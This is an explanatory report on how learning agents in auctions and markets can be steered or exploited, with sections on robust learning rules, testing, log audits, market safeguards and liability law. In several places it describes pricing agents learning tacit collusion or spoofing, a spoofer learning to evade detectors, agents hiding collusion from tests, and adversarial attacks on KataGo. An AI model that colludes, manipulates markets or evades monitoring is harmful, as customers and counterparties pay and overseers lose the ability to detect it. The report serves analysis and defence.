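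The CNA commentary objects that the committee watches regulated firms and would miss thousands of individuals who run their own bots. This is a real gap, since a survey of firms can't count them. But the commentary goes too far in claiming that a bot trading $10,000 adds as much to the danger as one trading $10 million, because a small order barely moves the price. Many small bots would matter in a large market only if their combined orders were large compared with what other traders were willing to absorb, and that amount can shrink within minutes.

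## Learning rules that resist steering

A company can choose only how its own agents learn. Multiplicative weights and similar rules are easy to steer because they favor actions with high total past rewards, so they can keep playing an action long after it has stopped doing well. Other rules abandon such actions sooner, and researchers have proved that an optimizer gains almost nothing by steering some of them.

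### Building a learner with low swap regret

Most of these proofs rely on swap regret, which compares the learner with an altered version of itself:

$$S_T = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u_t(\pi(a_t)) - u_t(a_t) \,\big].$$

Here $\pi$ assigns each action a replacement, which may be the action itself. Blum and Mansour's *From External to Internal Regret* gives the example of an investor who should have bought Microsoft instead every time he bought IBM. Ordinary regret covers only the choices of $\pi$ that replace every action with the same one, so it is never larger than swap regret.

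Blum and Mansour show how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. A learner with $N$ actions runs $N$ copies of the algorithm, one for each action. Copy $i$ works out what the learner should have done in the rounds when it played action $i$. Each round has three steps:

1. Each copy $i$ proposes a probability $q_{ij}$ for every action $j$.
2. The learner finds probabilities $p$ that satisfy $p_j = \sum_i p_i q_{ij}$ for every $j$, and draws its action from them.
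3. The learner multiplies the payoffs of all actions by $p_i$ and gives the result to copy $i$, which updates as usual.

The condition in step 2 means the learner could equally well pick copy $i$ with probability $p_i$ and follow its proposal. The copies' payoffs therefore add up to the learner's own. Each copy has low regret against any fixed action $j$, so the learner would have gained little by playing $j$ whenever it played $i$. The learner's total swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets.

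In the three-action game, an optimizer that played Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500 earned about 900 from a learner that always picked the action with the highest total. If the learner instead runs three copies of that rule, all three propose Left during the first half, so nearly all the experience goes to the Left copy. After 50 rounds of Bottom, that copy switches to Right. Real no-regret copies would randomize and react more slowly.

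The learner now starts to play Right, and the Right copy begins to receive payoffs. This copy has almost no record of losses from Mid, because the learner hardly ever played Right while the optimizer was playing Top. After one round it proposes Mid. From round 554 the learner plays Mid every time, and an optimizer that sticks to its plan loses nearly 900.

This protection requires more rounds of learning. Blum and Mansour's bound on swap regret grows like $\sqrt{TN\log N}$, compared with $\sqrt{T\log N}$ for ordinary regret. By these bounds, a bidder with 100 possible bids needs about 100 times as many rounds to reach the same average regret. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) gives a method that avoids this dependence on the number of actions, but the number of rounds it needs rises very steeply as the target for average regret falls.

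Internal regret, a related measure, is the gain from replacing only one action. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) points out that this gain can be small just because a bidder spreads its choices over many bids. For example, a bidder that picks among 100 bids at random uses each one in about 1% of rounds, so replacing any one of them gains very little. Low internal regret is therefore not very informative about a bidder with many possible bids.

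### Why steering stops paying

In the three-action game, the optimizer's total profit is at most twice the learner's swap regret. The optimizer earns nothing when the learner plays Left and loses 2 when the learner plays Mid, so the optimizer can profit only when the learner plays Right. Let $q$ be the share of those Right rounds in which the optimizer plays Bottom. The optimizer earns an average of $4q-2$ per round in them. The learner gets 0 and would have averaged $2q-1$, half the optimizer's profit, by playing Mid instead.

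Deng and colleagues proved the general limit by grouping rounds in the same way. Rounds in which the learner's action is not a best response add to its swap regret, so a learner with low swap regret can't have many of them.

Low swap regret is also necessary for protection in every game. If a learner's swap regret can grow in proportion to $T$, an optimizer can earn more than its Stackelberg value against that learner in at least one game. The learner may still be safe in other games, and auctions allow simpler defences.

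### A bidder that learns from its other values

Bidders need something more specific than low swap regret at each value, as the auction with values of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 shows. The mean-based buyer in that auction had only two bids, so its swap regret was low when each value is considered separately. The seller still collected 400 over 1,200 rounds, while the best fixed price would have earned 300.

When the item was worth 1/2, the buyer kept buying to the end and its running total finished at zero. If it had stopped after round 800, as it did when the item was worth 1/4, its total would have been 200, which is the 300 it gained in the free rounds minus the 100 it lost between then and round 800.

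The seller would then have collected 200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer bought at every value, and 100 in the last 400 rounds, when the buyer bought only at a value of 1. In a game of $T$ rounds, the total is $T/6 + T/12 = T/4$, the same revenue as from the best fixed price.

Regret across values measures this mistake as how much more the buyer would have earned at one value by placing the bids it placed at a lower one. Braverman and colleagues keep this regret low by giving the learner extra actions at each value, such as "bid as if the item were worth 1/4". The learner tracks their results as it does for ordinary bids.

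A buyer without this regret does at least as well at each value as it would by bidding the way it does at a lower value. This restores the term $u_j$ that was missing from the seller's linear program. The average outcome then meets the conditions of an auction in which the buyer does best by reporting its value honestly. With a single buyer, no such auction earns more than the best fixed price. If several buyers all use the rule, the seller cannot earn more than it would by running the best one-shot auction every time.

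The rule learns slowly, though. When values can fall anywhere in a range, its ordinary regret over $T$ auctions grows like $T^{7/8}$, according to *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024). Ignoring constants, that is about 178,000 over a million auctions, compared with 1,000 for a rule whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

### Learning thresholds instead of bids

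Kumar and colleagues found a faster defence by changing what the bidder learns. Zhao then showed that the change works with any no-regret algorithm.

Suppose a bidder's value for an item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the bidder can bid 0, 1/4 or 1/2. A sensible bidder never bids less for a more valuable item, so the share of values assigned to each bid fully describes its strategy. If the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, it bids 0 for values up to 0.3, 1/4 for values between 0.3 and 0.6, and 1/2 for values above that.

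Enlarging one share moves the thresholds between bids, so the bidder changes its bid only for values right at a threshold. The gradient measures how fast the expected payoff changes as each share grows. Zhao's method gives this gradient to an ordinary no-regret algorithm as if its entries were the payoffs of the bids. The algorithm returns probabilities, which the bidder uses as its new shares.

The method defeats a falling reserve price because gains from high values no longer accumulate in favour of high bids. Suppose the bidder uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1 and starts with three equal shares, so that it bids 1/2 when its value is above a threshold of 2/3. The seller sets the reserve at 1/2. In each round, the lead of the 1/2 bid grows by the threshold minus 1/2. This increase is 1/6 at first, but it shrinks as the threshold falls towards 1/2, so the lead levels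 off. A bidder with a value of 1 would gain 1/2 every round, but the method doesn't count that gain.

When the seller lowers the reserve to 1/4, a bid of 1/4 earns 1/4 more per round than a bid of 1/2. After about 116 rounds, only a tenth of the winning bids are still 1/2. The switch takes almost the same number of rounds whether the high reserve lasted 400 rounds or 40,000. The mean-based buyer that learned separately for each value took 800 rounds to switch after 400 rounds of the high reserve, and would have taken 80,000 after 40,000.

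For $n$ bidders who all use the method, Zhao proves that

$$\text{expected revenue} \;\le\; M\,T + \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i ,$$

where $M$ is the expected revenue of the best one-shot auction and $R_i$ is the regret bound of bidder $i$'s underlying algorithm. With multiplicative weights and $K$ possible bids above 0, the extra revenue is at most of order $n\sqrt{T\log K}$. Each bidder's regret grows like $\sqrt{T\log K}$, and no algorithm can guarantee a slower rate.

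The proof compares each round with an honest auction. In the first round after the reserve falls, the bidder still bids 1/2 for values above 1/2, and 1/4 for values between 1/4 and 1/2. The seller collects 0.3125 on average, more than the 0.25 it would earn from the best fixed reserve. An honest auction that sold to the bidder at the same values would charge 1/4 for every sale and earn 0.1875 on average.

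The difference of 0.125 equals the underlying algorithm's loss in that round, as the algorithm calculates it, compared with always choosing a bid of 0. Zhao proves the corresponding equality for every round and any number of bidders. The honest auctions can't average more than $M$, and the losses can't add up to more than the algorithms' regret, so the seller's total excess is at most that regret.

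The seller may change the auction in every round, provided that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of 0 costs nothing. First-price, second-price and all-pay auctions with reserves meet both conditions, and so does the plan of giving items away and then charging high prices. The bidder has to know how its own values are distributed and what every possible bid would have won and cost. In a first-price auction, it can work out what each bid would have won and cost from the lowest winning bid.

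Kumar and colleagues had proved a similar limit for first-price auctions with changing reserves. With one bidder, the seller's excess is at most $\sqrt{2KT}$. Their learner uses gradient ascent, which moves the strategy a small step in the direction of higher payoff. If a step leaves the permitted range, the learner moves to the nearest permitted strategy. When the competition is stable, the learner's regret grows only like $\log T$.

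They attributed much of the robustness to this immediate correction. A "lazy" version, which keeps an unlimited running sum and corrects it only when it bids, retains too much of the past. But Zhao's theorem also covers the lazy version if it learns shares of values, so the change of representation seems to matter more than the immediate correction. Zhao leaves open whether gradient ascent with immediate correction is still robust when the bidder learns separately for each value.

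A second version by Kumar and colleagues doesn't require the distribution of values. It treats all values as equally likely, and the revenue limit still holds, even when several bidders all use it. An advertiser who reports false values to this program gains at most an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$. This gain is measured in hindsight, taking the competing bids as given, so the guarantee may not cover the lies that Kolumbus and Nisan studied, which can be profitable because they change what rival agents learn.

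### Games beyond a single item

In other games, a strategy may be a long plan. A player who chooses one of 100 bids for each of ten possible values has $100^{10}$ plans, and the Blum and Mansour construction would need a copy of the algorithm for each plan. *Efficient $\Phi$-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that the construction seems of little use at that scale.

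The meaning of swap regret for such plans is also unclear. Suppose a bidder's value is either low or high, and in both cases it bids 0 or 1 with equal probability. This could be an even mixture of "always bid 0" and "always bid 1", or of "bid 1 only when the value is high" and "bid 1 only when the value is low". A rule that replaces "always bid 1" with another plan changes the first mixture but not the second, although both mixtures give the same bid probabilities at each value.

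Polytope swap regret, which Mansour and colleagues introduced in 2022, settles this by using the description most favourable to the learner in every round. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, propose profile swap regret instead. It summarizes the whole history by the average joint play,

$$\phi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \otimes y_t ,$$

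where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the two players' strategies in round $t$, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. It then uses the most favourable way to split this average into pairs of strategies, and measures what the learner would have gained by best-responding within each pair.

Their result covers two-player games with private information, such as auctions, and games with several moves in sequence, such as bargaining. An optimizer can't beat its Stackelberg value by a lasting amount per round if and only if the learner's average profile swap regret goes to zero. They also give an algorithm that achieves this in a practical number of steps. But calculating the profile swap regret of a finished game is NP-hard, so an outsider may be unable to check it from the record.

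The algorithm needs the optimizer's actual strategies as input. A learner that observes only its own possible payoffs needs low polytope swap regret to get the same protection, and Mansour and colleagues' algorithm for achieving that takes exponential time.

The table compares the four methods, leaving out constants. For the last method, $d$ measures the size of the game.

| Method | Where it works | Most the other side can gain from steering | Information the learner needs |
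|---|---|---|---|
| Braverman and colleagues | Single-item auctions, finite list of values | $T^{3/4}$ | Results of its own bids |
| Kumar and colleagues | First-price auctions with changing reserves | $\sqrt{KT}$ with one bidder | Lowest winning bid |
| Zhao | Single-item auctions that meet the two conditions | $n\sqrt{T\log K}$ | Result of every possible bid, own distribution of values |
| Arunachaleswaran and colleagues | Two-player games with private information or several moves | $\sqrt{dT}$ | The optimizer's strategies |

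Zhao's method has the best bound for a single-item auction. With 100 possible bids, $\sqrt{T\log K}$ is about a fifth of $\sqrt{KT}$. A company whose agent also negotiates or trades would need the broader protection in the last row.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that learners with no profile swap regret are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other learning algorithm does at least as well against every optimizer and clearly better against some. In the free-fall contract, a mean-based contractor earned 960 and one with low swap regret would have earned less. The two results are compatible because a learner that does better against that company must do worse against some other opponent.

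### What the guarantees leave open

These rules limit what the seller can take, but they don't necessarily leave the buyer better off. In the auction with three values, a robust buyer facing a fixed price of 1 keeps nothing, whereas the mean-based buyer kept 150 while the seller steered it. An optimizer can also still collect its Stackelberg value, which is at least as much as it would earn in a Nash equilibrium.

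The limits are too loose to be useful in short campaigns. With 100 possible bids and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bound of Kumar and colleagues allows the seller to earn up to 447 more than the best fixed price over 1,000 auctions. That price earns 250 and all the items together are worth only 500, so the bound rules out nothing. Over a million auctions, the permitted excess is about 6% of the fixed-price revenue. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis showed that an optimizer can collect gains of order $\sqrt{T}$ from common learners in zero-sum games.

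With several bidders, Zhao's limit on revenue applies only if all of them adopt the method. An advertiser that adopts it alone still gets low regret, but the theorem then doesn't limit the seller's total revenue. The theorem also assumes that values are independent across bidders and that their distribution stays fixed. An advertiser whose product sells mostly in December violates the second assumption, and budgets add the problems described earlier.

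These rules also don't guarantee low prices for customers. In the pricing model of *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prices stayed high even though one of the two sellers had no swap regret.

### Training against opponents that adapt

None of these proofs covers a neural network trained by reinforcement learning or a language model that adapts through its prompt. Zhao's proof requires the payoff to be concave in a short list of shares, meaning that mixing two strategies never does worse than the average of their results. A neural network's payoff is not concave in its millions of parameters. The small language model that lost nearly every round of matching pennies was training throughout with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

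Developers can instead train such agents against opponents that try to exploit them. The best result described so far is the Advantage Alignment model of Piche and colleagues, which a naive learner could not exploit. That is a weak test, though, because a naive learner doesn't plan around how its opponent responds.

Researchers have tested this kind of defence much harder in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by causing KataGo to make serious blunders, not by playing Go well by ordinary standards. The weakness remained after KataGo had trained against the attack.

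In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences: training KataGo on hand-built examples of the attack, alternating between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and using a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

Go should be an easy case for a defender, because the rules are fixed and both players see the whole board, neither of which is true of markets. However, a real attacker would have less access to its target than the Go researchers had, because they could play as many practice games against KataGo as they liked.

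A company can sometimes avoid relying on this kind of training. An advertiser could use a neural network to estimate what each ad slot is worth and a rule like Zhao's to choose the bid. The proof would then apply to the bidding, as long as the network's estimates behave like independent draws from a fixed distribution. But someone could still distort those estimates by feeding the network false data about users or clicks.

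## Testing, monitoring and legal responsibility

The proofs behind robust learning rules cover only some markets and some kinds of agent, so most companies have to test how their agents behave among others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers still test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will increasingly interact with one another in use.

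### Why an agent can pass alone and fail in company

In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. Suppose one program always charges 0.2% less than its competitor and the other always charges 27% more. If a tester holds the competitor's price at $100, the programs charge $99.80 and $127, and both look sensible. When the programs respond to each other, each round of updates multiplies their prices by about 1.27. A price that starts at $100 reaches $14 million after 50 rounds.

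Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "accidental steering" for failures in which several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. He traces these failures to agents' simplified models of one another. Many programs treat the behaviour of others as random noise or assume that no one is hostile.

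The Amazon programs followed fixed rules, but when agents learn, the result of a test also depends on what their opponents have learned so far. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained sellers new partners, most of the extra profit disappeared at once and then came back. A tester who watched only the first few thousand periods would have seen nearly competitive prices.

Groups of language models can drift in a similar way. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which models played a social dilemma over several generations, and each generation could inherit the strategies that had worked best. Copies of GPT-4 cooperated about 70% of the time at first and less later, while copies of Claude stayed between 80% and 90%. Testing only the first generation would have missed GPT-4's decline. Newer models may behave differently.

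### Tests before release

A developer can test the agent in a simulated market where it and many other kinds of learner all keep adapting. The opponents can include no-regret algorithms with different step sizes, Q-learners, language models and copies of the agent itself. Copies alone are not enough, because real competitors may learn differently. Hammond and colleagues point out that many results about whether learning converges unrealistically assume that everyone learns in roughly the same way.

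Average profit is a poor measure in such a test because a colluding agent earns a lot, so the developer also has to look at what customers and counterparties lose. If prices are high, the developer can force one agent to undercut the others and see whether they punish it, as researchers did with the simulated sellers and generators.

If none of 300 opponents drawn at random from a large population manages to exploit the agent, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that population would. But real attackers aren't a random sample, because they look for agents they can beat, and they may use a method that no opponent in the population uses.

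A developer can test an agent by training an opponent solely to exploit it. A natural benchmark is the opponent's Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn by committing to a strategy and having the agent respond optimally. If the opponent earns clearly more than that, it is gaining from the way the agent learns.

Such a test has to last long enough for the attacker to benefit. In the 1,000 auctions, a test that stopped after round 500 would have shown the bidder 250 ahead and the seller with no revenue. If the agent will learn in use, the developer also has to let it learn during the test, because an attack on a frozen copy can miss weaknesses in the update rule.

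A successful attack proves that an agent has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this attacker, with this much training and access, did not find one. In tests on Go programs, newly trained attackers beat every defence that had stopped the old ones. But if an attacker with unlimited practice and full knowledge of the agent gains little, a real attacker will probably gain little too.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) note in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that regulators testing a company's pricing software could try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, because such programs take in so many kinds of data. A company could also hide collusive behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

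The most realistic test would use the agents that competitors run. Companies have commercial reasons not to share them, so Hammond and colleagues suggest governments could help coordinate joint tests, for example through their AI safety institutes.

### Estimating regret from logs

Once an agent is in use, its records show how it behaves in the real market. Hartline and colleagues propose that regulators require every pricing algorithm to pass an audit of these records. They count a seller as non-colluding if each of its prices is close to a best response to the competition it faced. The audit measures this by swap regret, which they call calibrated regret:

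$$R(c) = \sum_p \max_q \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t(p)\,\big[(q-c)\,x_t(q) - (p-c)\,x_t(p)\big].$$

Here $\pi_t(p)$ is the probability that the seller charged $p$ in round $t$, $x_t(p)$ is the quantity it would have sold at that price, and $c$ is its cost per unit. In every round, the seller must record its price probabilities, the price it drew and the quantity it sold.

The log contains no sales figures for prices that the seller didn't charge. The audit fills this gap by dividing each observed quantity by the probability of the price that produced it. In the two-shop example, suppose shop A's rival always charges 10. On 90 days out of 100, A also charges 10 and sells to 50 customers a day. On the other ten days, it charges 6 and sells to all 100 customers.

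Since A charged 6 with probability one tenth, each sale at that price counts ten times. The ten days at 6 therefore represent 100 days with 100 customers each, or a profit of 600 a day. The same calculation for a price of 10 gives 500. A gave up 100 in profit on each of the 90 days it charged 10, so its regret averages 90 a day over the 100 days.

The audit can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a shop. The table shows four cases in which the shop's true cost is zero, the estimates are exact, and the regulator fails any shop with a regret above 10.

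| Shop A's price | Rival's price | Costs the regulator considers possible | Estimated regret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on 90% of days, 6 on the rest | 10 | 0 | 90 | Fails, correctly |
| 10 on 90% of days, 6 on the rest | 10 | 0 to 2 | 0 | Passes, wrongly |
| 6 on 99% of days, 10 on the rest | 6 | 0 | 3 | Passes, correctly |
| 6 every day | 6 | 0 | 200 | Fails, wrongly |

In the second row, the shop benefits from the regulator's uncertainty about its costs, because the audit uses whichever possible cost makes the seller look best. If each unit cost 2, both prices would earn 400 a day and charging 10 would be reasonable.

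*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports the same error in a simulation. Two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a regret threshold of 0.006, it would pass the test if the regulator accepted 0.3 as a possible cost, so the regulator would have to investigate the seller's real costs to catch it.

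The last row of the table shows the result for an honest shop that never experiments with its prices. The original audit required sellers to use every possible price now and then. The 2025 version drops this requirement but assumes the worst about unused prices: that a higher price would have sold as much as the nearest lower one. The shop sells to 50 customers at 6, so the audit assumes it could have sold to the same 50 at 10. The shop could have disproved this by occasionally charging 10.

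Both papers use swap regret because ordinary regret misses some collusion. The 2025 paper constructs a market in which one seller steers a mean-based rival, both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and both finish with no ordinary regret. In the model where one seller kept prices high by charging random prices, that seller would fail the audit because it has high swap regret, although its no-regret rival would pass.

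The amount of data needed is a bigger obstacle. With $k$ possible prices up to $\bar p$, a target regret of $r$, a minimum probability of $\underline\pi$ for each price and an error rate of $\alpha$, the proof requires

$$T \ge 2\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^2 \log\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}$$

rounds. For ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.01, a minimum probability of 1% and 95% confidence, that is about 170 billion rounds. After a million rounds, the test's margin of error would still be about 4, or four times the highest possible price, so every seller would fail. Hartline and colleagues concede that the bound is large and suits online markets with very frequent sales. Without the formal margin, a regulator could still use the estimates to decide whom to investigate, but they would not prove anything.

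A seller that had never colluded would also fail the test if its algorithm were badly designed. Hartline and colleagues reply that good algorithms are easy to obtain and that no profit-seeking company has a reason to use a bad one. This reply is weaker for language models, because companies choose them for their flexibility and they have no guarantee of low regret.

An owner can make a similar calculation to check whether others are exploiting its agent, with the advantage of knowing its own costs. The owner should look at recent rounds separately. The bidder in the 1,000 auctions had no regret over the whole period, but in rounds 501 to 600 it lost 50, which it would have avoided by bidding 0. An alarm based on the last 100 rounds would have gone off soon after the price rose. The owner would not know whether the seller was steering the agent or had just raised its price, but in either case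 the agent should stop buying.

Manipulators adapt to monitoring too. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofer learned to evade a series of improved detectors. The changes that hid its orders also made them less effective at misleading other traders, so a detector may reduce the damage even if a spoofer can evade it.

### Safeguards in the market itself

A market operator can limit the harm without knowing how any participant learns, but the evidence for most ways of doing so is mixed.

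Changing the auction format is hard to recommend in general, because simulations with different learners give conflicting results on whether first-price or second-price auctions produce low bids. Hammond and colleagues cite further work by Paes Leme and others in which automated bidders in second-price auctions never settled on bidding their true values, so the format lost its main attraction, honest bidding. The advice on price steps is also unclear, because Hammond and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cartea and others both as showing that larger steps between permitted prices obstruct collusion and in support of smaller steps.

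In a batch auction, an exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and executes them together at one price, so being a microsecond faster than a rival hardly matters. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied message records from the London Stock Exchange and estimated that races between fast traders accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. They calculated that ending these races would reduce the cost of liquidity by about 17%, though this is a forecast, not a measured effect of batch auctions. Batching does little to prevent collusion. Electricity markets already clear in batches, and simulated generators still learned to keep prices high in them.

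Price caps limit the damage. In the two-node grid, lowering the cap from 100 to 50 would cut plant A's profit from 4,100 to 1,600 an hour when it has no local rival. But a cap can also give sellers a price to settle on without talking. Knittel and Stango found evidence of this among US credit-card issuers in the 1980s, many of which charged exactly the highest interest rate their state allowed.

Circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too fast. A five-second pause preceded the recovery in the Flash Crash, though one case can't show how much the pause contributed. In the example of funds that sell when prices fall, the total fall reaches 12.9 and keeps growing without a halt. A halt after the fourth minute would limit it to about 7.6 if market makers returned and stayed. If they started to withdraw again, the halt would only postpone the crash.

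Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. Prices hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. The market was already weak, so the rule may not have been the only cause.

A mediator is a program that acts for everyone who chooses to hand over their decisions. Suppose one offers to set prices for the two shops, charging customers 10 at both if both sign up, and 6 at a shop that signs up alone. If B has signed up, A earns 500 by joining and at most 300 by staying out, so both join. In 2023, Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators of this kind in small simulated games, and the other agents learned to cooperate through them. That would be welcome in a social dilemma where cooperation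 harms no outsiders, but in a market it means that one program sets the prices of competing firms and customers pay more.

### Rules for trading algorithms

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, covers any trading in which a computer algorithm automatically sets individual parameters of an order, such as its price, quantity or timing. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading* (2026), the law exempts programs that only route orders or process completed trades. The definition doesn't depend on whether the algorithm learns, so the same rules apply to a neural network and a fixed formula.

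The law's technical standards require firms to test algorithms before using them, set limits on orders, watch for signs of manipulation and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Firms must also check that their systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the past six months. This capacity test can't show whether a rival could steer the algorithm or whether several algorithms would amplify one another's trades.

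On 26 February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors, whose practices had diverged. It covers governance, testing, outsourcing and the controls that check orders before they reach the market, and it touches on the growing use of artificial intelligence. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* reports that the briefing draws on a review that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets, and that it gives guidance on hard and soft blocks. A hard block rejects an order outright, while a soft block lets someone at the firm override the rejection. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the briefing is not binding and that firms don't have to explain why they depart from it.

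Companies that use algorithms to trade wholesale electricity or gas in the EU have had similar duties since 2024 under a separate law, REMIT. Neither law covers advertising auctions or retail prices.

Rules against market manipulation give different weight to intent. Under the UK's Market Abuse Regulation, which comes from EU law, an order can be manipulative if it is likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. In a civil case, the regulator doesn't have to prove that the trader meant to mislead. A market maker whose algorithm had learned to post large buy orders before selling could therefore break the rule without knowing it. Criminal charges in the UK require proof of the defendant's state of mind.

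The US ban on spoofing covers orders placed with the intent to cancel them. In 2015, in the first criminal case under the ban, a jury convicted Michael Coscia after hearing testimony from the programmer who wrote the trading software to Coscia's instructions. If an algorithm learns to spoof by itself, there are no such instructions, but prosecutors could look for evidence that the firm noticed the pattern and let it continue. This gives regulators a good reason to require firms to keep logs.

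US regulators can also act against a firm with poor controls without proving that it intended to disrupt the market. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the company more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million for inadequate safeguards.

### Antitrust law and shared pricing software

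Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Competitors who keep prices high only by anticipating one another's reactions do not break it. Hartline and colleagues quote a 1993 decision in which the Supreme Court called this kind of tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful". They also cite Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, who doubted that a court could order a company to set prices without considering how its competitors would react.

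Two sellers whose algorithms learned to punish price cuts would probably escape liability under this rule, because they never communicated and neither company asked for the outcome. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but they need more than parallel prices to rule out independent decisions. Agents can also coordinate by exchanging messages, which leaves a record. METR found that OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

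The recent cases concern competitors that use the same pricing software. Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued casino-hotels that used software from Cendyn, and two federal appeals courts reached different results.

In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*. Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) explains that the hotels' contracts with Cendyn did not require them to charge any particular rate or coordinate with competitors. The guests also did not claim that the hotels had exchanged confidential prices through the software. According to LexBlog, the court refused to rehear the case in November 2025.

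On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), no federal appeals court had previously let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing go forward. The guests allege that competing hotels gave Cendyn current, non-public data on prices and occupancy, and received recommendations based on the pooled data. The hotels allegedly followed about 90% of these recommendations, according to PYMNTS. The guests also allege that a hotel needed a special override to depart from a recommendation, and that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did so (Alston & Bird, 2026).

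Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) stresses that the ruling doesn't establish how the software worked or whether anyone broke the law. The court cautioned that using the same software as a competitor is not always a violation. According to Foley & Lardner's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel Casinos* (2026), the alleged exchange of confidential data remains a key factor. That allegation could also explain much of the difference between the two rulings, since the Las Vegas complaint lacked it.

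Holland & Knight (2026) argues that the court was unusually sceptical of pricing algorithms in general, partly because of features that the complaint didn't mention. The firm says other courts could make such claims easier to bring if they followed this approach, which would create a broader risk for companies.

RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, settled similar claims with the US Department of Justice, and 26 landlords agreed to pay $141.8 million to private plaintiffs, according to LexBlog. These settlements don't establish that the software raised rents or that its users broke the law.

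All these cases rely on a human decision to share data or adopt a common program. They don't cover independent algorithms that learn to collude by watching public prices.

### Who answers for a learned strategy

The usual reply is that companies answer for the systems they deploy, which covers companies that use software to do something already illegal. When the Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, Attorney General Merrick Garland said that sharing information through software did not protect the scheme from antitrust law. *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot* (2026), from the campaign group Economic Liberties, likewise argues that cartel behaviour doesn't become legal when an algorithm carries it out. This principle doesn't help with tacit collusion, which is legal for human managers too.

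General liability law often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. Hammond and colleagues warn that if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable, and that courts have said little about what people should expect of AI agents. But harm becomes easier to foresee as evidence accumulates. Researchers had shown by 2020 that common learning algorithms can raise prices together, and they later showed that an agent rewarded only for profit can learn to spoof. A company that deploys such an agent today without testing for either behavior would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

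It may also be unclear how to divide responsibility when several agents cause harm together. Hammond and colleagues suggest that joint and several liability could help. A customer could then recover the whole loss from any one of the companies, and the companies would have to divide it among themselves. The rule works poorly when each company's agent behaved reasonably and the harm came only from their combination, as with the two textbook sellers.

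The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed that lawmakers ban certain kinds of pricing algorithm. Courts require evidence of an agreement partly because they cannot read managers' minds, but they can examine a program and run it. A neural network's code reveals little about what it will do, so Hartline and colleagues prefer to judge algorithms by their results. Their audit also partly answers Breyer's question, because a court could order a company to use a pricing algorithm with low swap regret, which the company can achieve whatever its competitors do.

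Few companies could supply as much data as Hartline and colleagues' current proofs require. Regulators could more easily enforce duties to test agents against other learning agents, keep usable logs and maintain a way to switch the agents off, because they can check compliance without having to judge intent. MiFID II already imposes most of these duties on trading firms, but it does not require them to test against agents that learn. Hotels, landlords and online shops can deploy learning agents without meeting any of the directive's requirements.
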